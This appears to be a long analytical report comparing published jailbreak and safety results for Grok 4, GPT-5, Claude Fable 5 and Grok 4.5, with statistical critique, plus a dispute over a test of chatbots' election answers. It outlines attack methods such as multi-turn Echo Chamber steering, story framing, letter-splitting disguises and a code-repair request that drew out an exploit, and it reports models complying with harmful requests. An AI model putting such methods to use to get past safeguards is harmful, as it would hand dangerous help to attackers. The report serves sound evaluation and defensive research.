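NeuralTrust, a Barcelona firm, sells red-teaming and a gateway that monitors whole conversations for signs of attack. It tested Grok 4 with a multi-turn jailbreak in which each message looks harmless, the kind of attack such a gateway is meant to catch. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes manual tests through xAI's API between 9 and 11 July, with no system prompt. The attack succeeded 67% of the time for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin.

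Pignati doesn't give the number of trials, and neither does SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, which reported the same three rates. That number matters for hand-run tests. If 67% means two successes in three, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%. A rate of 30% needs at least ten attempts, and three successes in ten would give an interval of 7% to 65%. The test showed that the attack could work on Grok 4, but not how often or whether one goal was easier than another.

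Pignati also compares Grok 4's 30–67% with 10% for a "hardened" GPT-4o. Grok 4 had no system prompt in that comparison, while GPT-4o had extra protection, and SplxAI's results show how much such a difference can affect the scores.

Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in a later NeuralTrust paper, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*. They tried a related attack by hand on five models, with three harmful tasks and at most four attempts at each. The attack succeeded on all three tasks with Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3, and on two with GPT-4.1, so Grok 4 was not unusually vulnerable among these models. Alobaid and colleagues also believe that the services they attacked had safety instructions in their system prompts. If so, a system prompt that stops SplxAI's attacks may not stop a multi-turn attack.

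Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and red-teaming, sent Grok 4 three sets of 100 prompts through the API and scored the answers by hand. The firm's *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports unsafe answers to 90% of jailbreak prompts, 15% of overtly malicious requests and 11% of milder ones, such as requests for misinformation. With sets of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 82–95%, 9–24% and 6–19%. The firm doesn't say whether it used a system prompt. It also attributes the antisemitic posts on X to Grok 4, whereas Nolan attributes them to the earlier version.

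SplxAI's claim that Grok 4 offered "no resistance at all" without a system prompt looks too strong given Holistic AI's results. If Holistic AI also used no system prompt, the model handled at least 85% of plain harmful requests safely and failed mainly under attack. NeuralTrust also met resistance when Grok 4 flagged its early attempts as too direct.

All three firms sell protection against the weaknesses they found. Microsoft had a commercial interest in finding fewer weaknesses, because it was preparing to offer Grok 4 on its Azure cloud. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) reports that Microsoft red-teamed the model throughout July. On its catalogue page, *Grok 4*, Microsoft tells customers that it found the model "less aligned" in evaluations than other models it sells directly.

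Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, which covers a later version of Grok, reports significantly higher jailbreak success rates than for other models. Microsoft requires customers to use both safety instructions in the system prompt and its own content filter, and warns that these safeguards will probably not remove all the risks. Because Microsoft sells the model, it has little reason to exaggerate the model's faults. Its report is therefore better evidence for Grok's low ranking than the three firms' reports, although it doesn't show whether their exact rates are right.

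### What xAI measured

For the August model card, xAI wrote harmful queries that showed clear intent to commit a range of crimes and translated them into English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, producing thousands in total. It sent them first without a jailbreak, then with one in the user's message, and then with one in the system prompt. The last test represents an API customer who writes hostile standing instructions. xAI didn't run that test for the app because app users can't write their own system prompt.

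Through the API, the answer rate was 0.00 on plain queries, 0.00 with user jailbreaks and 0.01 with system jailbreaks. In the app, it was 0.00 on plain queries and 0.01 with user jailbreaks. Any rate below 0.5% rounds to 0.00, so a reported 0.00 on 3,000 queries could include up to 14 harmful answers.

xAI credits these results partly to its own system prompt, which contained a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, but it doesn't publish the rates without them. SplxAI had measured that missing configuration. The two sources agree that the prompt makes a large difference, and SplxAI's 98.81% with a basic prompt is not far from xAI's result. There is no contradiction between them, although a reader who saw only the 0.42% and the 0.00 would think there was.

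AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) reports that in the week after the model card came out, Grok 4 still complied with a plain, one-sentence request for procedures to make a nerve agent, though it stopped soon afterwards. The blog suggests that xAI's test queries may have been unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated an intention to do harm. The nerve agent request gave no purpose, so this could explain why Grok 4 answered it despite the card's rate of 0.00.

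It would not explain why Grok answered when, according to the card, input filters reject requests about chemical weapons. Either the filter missed this request or it was not yet running. AI Lab Watch also notes that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt only in late August, so some users may not have had the configuration described in the card on the day it was published. One request doesn't disprove a rate measured on thousands, but it is the best evidence from the summer that the product differed from the card's description.

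By September, at least one xAI model could not be tested through the company's API without a system prompt, as SplxAI had tested Grok 4. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company puts a fixed safety prompt before every conversation with that model and appends the customer's own instructions to it.

### Grok 4.1 and the jailbreaks that lowered the rate

xAI reused its refusal test for the next version and discovered a mistake. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, the company disclosed that its previous cards had reported results for the English queries only. The Grok 4 figures therefore did not cover the six languages that the card described. xAI corrected this itself, and an outsider could hardly have done so, because the queries are private.

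| Model | Languages tested | Plain | User jailbreak | System jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, API | English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4, app | English | 0.00 | 0.01 | not tested |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | six | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | six | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rise from 0.00 to 0.07 on plain requests may not mean that Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4. xAI warns that the old and new results are not directly comparable. If each of six languages supplied a sixth of the queries and Grok 4.1 still answered almost none in English, it would have to answer about 8% of those in the other five languages to reach 7% overall. Grok 4 might have done the same if xAI had tested it in those languages.

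It is stranger that adding a jailbreak cut the answer rate from 7% to 2%, a resilience gap of −5 percentage points.

Grok 4.1 may have recognised the single-turn jailbreak templates xAI used, since templates tend to share features that a model can learn to associate with misuse. A request that looks ambiguous by itself no longer does when it is placed inside an obvious jailbreak template. In TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025), NeuralTrust's Ahmad Alobaid says that attacks used on their own often rely on patterns models have already learned to guard against.

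The attacks may also have been weak. When Alobaid and colleagues automated their tests on seven OpenAI and Google models, a well-known static single-turn jailbreak worked 9.5% of the time, and never on the OpenAI models, while their multi-turn attack worked 45% of the time. But weak attacks alone would have left the answer rate at 7%. Since the rate fell, the templates must have prevented useful answers to some requests the model would otherwise have answered, whether by revealing the attacker's intent or by garbling the request so badly that the reply was useless. An English template around a Japanese request might also have triggered the model's English safety training, but xAI doesn't publish the breakdown by language needed to test this.

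The apparent drop from 7% to 2% under jailbreaks may come from how xAI counted. The Grok 4.1 card says xAI measured whether jailbreaks caused the model to answer requests "it previously would have refused". Taken literally, this means the 2% is a share of the 93% of requests that Grok 4.1 refused without a jailbreak, so the attacks added about two percentage points to the original 7%. This reading may be wrong, because the Grok 4 card describes adding jailbreaks to the same full set of queries.

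Which reading is correct hardly matters to someone trying to misuse the model. An attacker could leave the jailbreak off, or try each request both ways, and get a harmful answer to between 7% and 9% of these requests. xAI did not test attackers who hold a conversation and adapt, so the 2% figure shouldn't reassure anyone about them.

The same card has evidence that attacks weakened one layer, the input filter, which xAI tested separately on requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The filter missed 3% of plain biology requests and 20% of those with an attack added. For chemistry, the miss rate rose from 0% to 12%. The attack templates may differ from those used on the model, so the filter and model results are only loosely comparable.

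In the risk management framework published with the Grok 4 card, xAI (2025) committed to releasing a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. AI Lab Watch points out that xAI did not specify whether this limit applies with jailbreaks. The filter alone would meet the limit on plain requests but not under attack. The model might refuse many of the requests the filter misses, but xAI gives no combined figure.

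### Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, again describes a test in six languages. The rate of harmful answers was 0.00 on plain requests. With jailbreaks in the user's message it was 0.01 for the ordinary version and 0.02 for one in which several copies of the model work together, and with jailbreaks in the system prompt it was 0.00 for both. Attacks no longer lowered the rate. On AgentHarm, the public set of malicious tasks for AI agents, the model did worse than before, with a rate of 0.30 and no jailbreak, against 0.14 for Grok 4.

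xAI had meanwhile changed how it taught the model to refuse. It trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, where the Grok 4 card had relied heavily on putting the policy in the system prompt. In principle this protects a customer who writes no system prompt at all.

xAI also tested hostile system prompts in an automated audit, in which a tool builds detailed scenarios and presses the model to cooperate with misuse. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, up from 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI describes this as a side effect of the model's getting better at following system prompts. In the refusal test, jailbreaks in the system prompt had a success rate of 0.00. The audit used elaborate scenarios and the refusal test used fixed templates around single requests, so the two results, both published by xAI in the same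 document, differ about as much as the figures in many disputes between developers and outsiders. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to probe its refusals, but the card does not include their results.

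## Voting questions and the dispute over which Claude was tested

A nonprofit found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about how to vote. The questions were harmless and the test used no jailbreaks, so a failure was a wrong answer. Around the US midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its API. The test setup also mattered for Grok 4, whose safety scores depended heavily on whether the tester supplied a system prompt.

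### The nonprofit's test

Page Gardner announced the results on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to run the test. By the announcement, Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers from seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews and AI Mode features of Google Search.

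The questions were about candidates and voting rules in 63 close House, Senate and governor's races. Dewey Digital copied them word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what many people type into a search engine. People may word their questions to a chatbot differently, for example by describing their own circumstances.

In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven services supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

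Gardner's announcement does not specify who or what graded the answers, how many the October sample contained, which version of Claude produced them, or how refusals were graded. When Dewey Digital asked a group of voting questions in both English and Spanish, 14% of the English replies and 32% of the Spanish ones were a refusal, an error or no answer at all. If 14% of the October sample were such non-answers and counted as correct, the error rate among real answers would be about 16%, not 13.9%. A chatbot can also score better than its rivals just by declining more often.

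### What the developers had published

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) appeared in April, with results for two models.

| What Anthropic measured | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to 600 election requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate responses in simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% |
| Even-handedness on political topics | 95% | 96% |
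| Midterm questions on which Claude searched the web | 92% | 95% |

Half of the 600 requests were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude passed if it declined the harmful ones and helped with the rest. A helpful reply that gave a voter an outdated deadline would presumably have passed. Anthropic's 99.8% therefore doesn't contradict the nonprofit's one in three, because Anthropic measured whether Claude followed its usage policy and the nonprofit measured whether Claude got the facts right.

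The web search figure is more relevant. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings, and concluded that users "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". But a model that searches can still find an unreliable page or misread the results.

Anthropic's figure puts a limit on how much of the nonprofit's result a failure to search could explain. Suppose that Claude searched on 92% of the nonprofit's questions, and that every answer it gave without searching was wrong. Those answers would account for 8 percentage points of error. To reach 33% overall, Claude would still have to get this share of the searched answers wrong:

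(33.3 − 8) ÷ 92 ≈ 28%

So either Claude searched much less often in the nonprofit's test than in Anthropic's, or it made many mistakes even when it had search results. A question about who is running in 2026 obviously calls for a search, but one about voter identification may seem answerable from memory.

Anthropic had a direct way to measure accuracy by 2024, when its *Testing and mitigating elections related risks* described how outside experts ask Claude questions, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, and check the replies. This testing showed that an earlier Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements. The April 2026 post has no accuracy figure.

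OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) has none either. It describes what OpenAI built into ChatGPT, including links to official sources and, by 20 October, voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

Microsoft said in response to the test that it has improved Copilot's election answers, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Copilot may well have improved since October, which would be consistent with the one-in-four figure, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out by how much.

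### The objection and the reply

NPR also reported the exchange over Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

The April post indicates which safeguards Anthropic might have had in mind. In claude.ai, the system prompt tells the model to be politically neutral, and a banner directs people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote, a service from Democracy Works. Programmers who use the developer interface get neither and have to switch on web search themselves.

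The neutrality instructions are unlikely to correct a wrong registration deadline. The banner appears beside the answer without changing it, so it could not lower the share of wrong answers, though it might keep some voters from acting on them. Search could make a large difference because, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*, a model's training ends well before polling day, and anything current about a race has to come from web pages.

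Some evidence suggests that Claude did have search in at least part of the test. Gardner reports 1,571,181 citations across the seven services, or about ten per answer, and lists Claude among the services that supplied them. If the disputed answers also came with citations, a lack of search can't explain the errors.

Even an accurate test of claude.ai in early October would have measured a product that was about to change. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on 15 October that Claude would start using Democracy Works' database. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dated the change to later that month, so the nonprofit probably collected most or all of its October sample before the change.

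Most voters who consulted Claude may have done so after the nonprofit's tests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, reported that elections and voting made up 0.51% of US conversations on claude.ai in a recent week. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The nonprofit's figure may therefore be right for the first weeks of October but too high for Election Day, when the most people were asking.

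The objection also affects the ranking of the chatbots, which Gardner presents as a main finding. AI Overviews are a feature of Google's search page, so the testers presumably saw the finished product. If they reached Claude partly through the developer interface, they compared a finished product with something closer to a bare model, which would be unfair to Anthropic even if every answer was graded correctly. But the developer interface still matters, because other companies build chatbots on it, and voters who use those chatbots get whatever safeguards those companies have added.

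### A fair test of the objection

To settle the matter, a tester could put the same questions to the same version of Claude on the same day in three configurations:

- the developer interface with no system prompt and no web search
- the developer interface with web search
- claude.ai with the settings that a new user gets

Graders would check each answer against the rules election offices had published by that day, without knowing which configuration had produced it. They would count refusals separately and note whether a banner appeared. If claude.ai made far fewer errors than the developer interface without search, Anthropic's objection would be correct, and the results from the middle configuration would show how much of the improvement came from search alone. If all three did about equally badly, the nonprofit would be right that the choice of interface hardly mattered.

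The questions should include voting rules that have changed recently, since a model is most likely to get these wrong from memory. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) chose the ten states for its own set of 2,400 chatbot answers partly because their rules had changed recently.

The test would also have to be large enough, because "comparable" is a weak claim if the nonprofit checked only a few answers on the web interface. With 17 errors in 50 answers, for example, the exact 95% interval for the true error rate would run from 21% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from one in three to one in five, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 170 answers from each interface. Detecting a fall to ChatGPT's one in ten would take about 45 from each.

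Anthropic could run this test itself, following a precedent from 2024. That year, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert raters had found about half of the answers from five AI models inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 had produced the false claim that Californians can vote by text message. Meta objected that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not the product the public uses, and said it had rerun the questions in Meta AI, its consumer chatbot. Rerunning the questions is the right response to such a dispute, though outsiders can check the result only if the company publishes the answers.

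### Web search on or off

When testers turn on web search, their results depend partly on the websites the chatbot finds. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. The guides often contained errors, which the chatbots had often taken from websites that also appeared to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The Post found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships for reliable election data had not prevented significant errors. But the Post asked for lists of races and candidates rather than explanations of how to register, so its results can't show whether the partnerships improved answers about voting rules.

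Search can also introduce false information that a model would not have learned in training. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reported that the firm's numbers had already appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 midterm races. A model without search would have had no information about either these polls or the real ones.

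### Early versions

Developers sometimes give outsiders a model before launch and keep training it in the meantime. Arrieta and colleagues had early access to OpenAI's o3-mini, and xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20. If the developer then adds safety training, the failure rate the outsiders measured will be higher than the released model's. If it trains the model to follow instructions more closely, the measured rate may be too low, because a more obedient model can be easier to misuse. The testers can find out whether the rate changed only by repeating part of their test on the released version.

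AI products keep changing after launch under the same name. Grok 4 complied with AI Lab Watch's request about a nerve agent in August 2025 but stopped complying soon afterwards. Two people who tested "Grok 4" a few weeks apart could have got opposite results without either making a mistake, so a test report should give the exact version and the test dates.

### Filters that only the app has

A filter in a consumer app can lower the failure rate, as DeepSeek's risk control system did for R1. It can also make a good result hard to interpret, because someone who gets a refusal may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or the filter.

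Some safeguards change an output instead of blocking it. When asked for images of election interference, OpenAI now produces cartoon-style illustrations, so people are less likely to mistake them for evidence. Given the same images, a tester who counted every such illustration as a failure would report a higher failure rate than one who counted only realistic images.

### Reasoning on or off

With many models, the user, the programmer or the service can switch reasoning on or off. This setting can change a result by more than the difference between most rival models. In a test of 179 harmful requests, attacks on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded 99.4% of the time with reasoning off and 23.5% with it on.

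Neither figure necessarily matches the rate users encounter. If a service switched reasoning on for a random half of such requests, its rate would be about 61%.

Reasoning may help a model work out the purpose of a disguised request, but it doesn't always make the model safer. On xAI's plain harmful requests, Grok 4.1 did slightly worse with reasoning than without. A tester who has measured a model in only one of these settings can't assume that the other is safer, or by how much.

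## Flagship closed models jailbroken within days of launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and by the next day two security firms had each published successful attacks on it. In the summer of 2026, outside testers also broke Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 within days of their launches. A launch-week jailbreak refutes a developer's safety results only if the developer had claimed something that a single successful attack can disprove.

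### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI had trained earlier models to refuse harmful requests. For GPT-5 it switched to "safe completion", which trains the model to help as far as it safely can. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* reports that in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5 did better on malicious prompts than o3, which had the older training. In the system card, however, GPT-5's jailbreak results on StrongREJECT were comparable to those of o3 and GPT-4o.

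OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT differs from the public benchmark. According to the October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI takes a request from its own refusal test, inserts a known jailbreak, and has its own graders check the answer against its policies. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the score from the public benchmark's requests, and the score covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about.

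The addendum also reports how two versions of GPT-5 handled sensitive requests without a jailbreak. The scores below are shares of acceptable answers.

| Subject | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

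So the August version failed on about 22% of the violent requests without any jailbreak attempt. If OpenAI built these test sets around hard cases, as it did for GPT-5.5 Instant, failure rates in ordinary use would be lower.

The August version of GPT-5 got its two worst scores on tests that OpenAI did not have at launch and ran on it later. OpenAI itself found that this version failed 73% of the time on mental health, which neither of the firms that attacked GPT-5 in its first week mentions. The version OpenAI tested is dated a week after both firms had published, so it may not be exactly the model they attacked.

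### SPLX's scores

SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* on 8 August 2025. The firm had tested Grok 4 a month earlier under the name SplxAI. It repeated that test's design on GPT-5, this time also running GPT-4o in all three configurations. Higher scores are better.

| Configuration | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no system prompt | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
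| GPT-4o, no system prompt | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5, hardened prompt | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, hardened prompt | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

CyberScoop reported SPLX's verdict that the default GPT-5 was "nearly unusable" for businesses. That verdict is based on the first row, where the business score means little because it partly measures whether a chatbot refuses tasks outside its domain, and a model with no system prompt has no assigned domain. Without a system prompt, GPT-5 failed on safety about 86% of the time and GPT-4o about 80%.

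The results with the basic prompt are more worrying for OpenAI, since a company would normally give the model some instructions. With that prompt, GPT-4o's safety score is 37 points higher than GPT-5's, whereas OpenAI had found the two models comparable under known jailbreaks. Both findings could be right, because SPLX used other attacks, including one that disguises a request by breaking up its letters. But SPLX doesn't publish the basic prompt. It calls the prompt a generic safety instruction in one place and OpenAI's own internal layer in another, and a customer would need to know which it was.

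SPLX's numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. GPT-4o with no system prompt scored 33.78 on security in July and 81.95 in August. Either SPLX changed its attacks or grading, or OpenAI changed the model. Using the July score would shrink GPT-4o's lead over GPT-5 on security from 80 points to 32.

The hardened prompt lowered GPT-5's safety score by more than five points. The overall score fell from 57 to 55, although security and business alignment improved and trustworthiness stayed at 100. A plain average of the four categories would have risen from 61 to 69, so SPLX must weight the categories unequally, but it doesn't explain how. SPLX still lists as a takeaway that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade" safety.

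Microsoft's red-teaming is a rough outside check on SPLX's safety scores. With a basic prompt, Grok 4 scored 98.81 and GPT-5 scored 57.15, which would make Grok 4 much safer. Microsoft tested both models and came to the opposite view, judging GPT-5 favourably and warning customers about Grok 4. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI's success, but it was also selling Grok 4.

### NeuralTrust, FAR.AI and OpenAI's bounty

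NeuralTrust published on the same day as SPLX. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, describes a manual multi-turn attack that hid the harmful goal inside a story, a variation on the firm's earlier attack on Grok 4. He tried one goal, instructions for a Molotov cocktail, and reports a "successful instance". He rightly calls the results qualitative, but also writes that the story framing "increased the likelihood" of success, which he could not show without comparing success rates with and without the story.

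The research organisation FAR.AI attacked GPT-5 before its release, at OpenAI's invitation or at least with its cooperation. Its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), describes safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse that were stronger than o3's, but FAR.AI still got past all the real-time ones. OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before launch, so the finding applies to a version the public never used. OpenAI still knew before launch that a capable team could defeat an earlier version of its defences.

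OpenAI still treated jailbreaks as an open problem afterwards. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), announced on 5 September, invited researchers to find one universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat. This is a much harder target than NeuralTrust's. A jailbreak with an independent 90% chance of working on each question would get through all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

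None of the launch-week attacks contradicts the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI had reported a score under known jailbreaks that was at best comparable to the scores of older models, which people had also jailbroken.

### One success and a success rate

A single successful jailbreak disproves the claim that a model cannot be jailbroken, however many other attempts fail. For the most dangerous requests, one success may be all that matters.

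A rate needs a denominator. Suppose that a tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and succeeds exactly once. The exact 95% intervals for the success rate are:

| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5–100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3–44.5% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003–0.6% |

Any of these tests could have produced the same screenshot. A tester who keeps trying until something works will always have a success to post, unless they give up first.

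The number of testers matters as well. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and a thousand people each try ten times on launch day, about ten of the 10,000 attempts can be expected to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A famous model may therefore be jailbroken within hours, while an obscure and much weaker one lasts for months because hardly anyone has tried.

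A developer's report of zero failures has the same defect if it omits the number of attempts. Zero failures in 100 attempts is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 3.6%.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safety filters, which it calls classifiers. These pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice when this happens.

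In the launch post, Anthropic reported that one outside partner had found no compliance with harmful single-turn requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when any of 30 public jailbreak techniques was added. The post doesn't give the number of requests. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

Anthropic also acknowledged that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies that some succeeded on simple ones.

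Shortly after Fable 5 launched, the pseudonymous tester Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots on X that appeared to show useful answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which it called a known limitation of nearly all language models, but had not defeated the classifiers.

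The first part of this reply could well be right. With a fallback system, someone can ask Fable 5 a question and get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of the answer doesn't show which model wrote it.

Anthropic's other argument depends on defining "jailbreak" narrowly, as an attack that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with high-risk activities. But Anthropic later included safety training in its list of Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. An attack that overcomes trained refusals therefore does defeat a safeguard, though not the one Anthropic relies on most. Pliny's claim can be true in this weaker sense without contradicting the partner's figure of zero, which covered single-turn requests about hacking.

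On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, 0DIN, which maintains a catalogue of known jailbreaks, blames Pliny's post for the order. Anthropic instead traced the order to a different finding, reported by researchers at Amazon.

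Anthropic described the method in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

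Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that in one case Fable 5 also gave Amazon's researchers an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the behaviour as routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic's own list of uses puts exploit development in a high-risk category that Fable 5 should block, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

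Of all the launch-week findings about these models, this exploit comes closest to contradicting a developer's claim. The partner had reported zero compliance with harmful requests for exploit development, but Amazon obtained an exploit. The most likely explanation is that the partner's requests were recognisably harmful, while Amazon's looked like a request for repairs. If so, the partner's figure was accurate for the requests it tested, but those requests were too narrow a sample to show that Fable 5 would not write exploits.

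Anthropic trained a new classifier before bringing the model back. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, it blocks more than 99% of attempts that use Amazon's technique, the only one this figure covers, but also flags more harmless coding requests.

0DIN's own test is more informative than a single screenshot because 0DIN ran known attacks against several models. It found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so the real drop from 91 is probably smaller. An attack that works occasionally may also count the same as one that works every time. The Fable 5 result would conflict with the partner's result of zero only if at least one of the 11 jailbreaks got harmful hacking help from the model in a single message.

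After the model's return, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but the same output today would score CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

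If Anthropic's account of the screenshots is right, Pliny's jailbreak would also score zero. The scale is a sensible way to measure how much harm a jailbreak could do, which a success rate alone doesn't measure. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after a damaging dispute over a jailbreak it considered minor, and someone independent would have to judge what existing tools can already do.

### Grok 4.5

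SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Within hours, Pliny announced another jailbreak, with screenshots that appeared to show the model helping with illegal drugs, explosives, toxins and malware. The attack reportedly framed requests as academic and steered the model gradually over a conversation.

*Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails*, by the security vendor Penligent, examined what was public by 11 July. The safety page of Grok's developer had documents for earlier Grok models but no model card for Grok 4.5, and Penligent found no analysis of the jailbreak from the developer. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, which helped train the model, had said only that it added safeguards because of the model's hacking abilities.

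Pliny's claim therefore had no published refusal rate to contradict. It was also weak evidence that Grok 4.5 was completely uncensored, the boldest conclusion people drew from it. Pliny claimed "zero refusal", but the screenshots show only successes, so they can't establish how often the model refused.

FAR.AI found Fable 5 far harder to break than Grok 4.5 when it tested both models systematically for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The earlier public evidence against the two models had looked much the same, since the same person had posted similar screenshots on similar subjects soon after each launch.

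### What makes a jailbreak report checkable

To reproduce a jailbreak, another tester needs the full conversation, the model version, the interface and the settings. Counting every attempt, including failures, makes it possible to calculate a success rate. An expert should check whether the answer is correct, because a recipe that sounds confident but is useless breaks the developer's policy while giving a criminal little help. Finally, someone should repeat the attack later in a new conversation.

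The table applies these requirements to the public reports. The last two columns rely on SecurityWeek's and Penligent's accounts.

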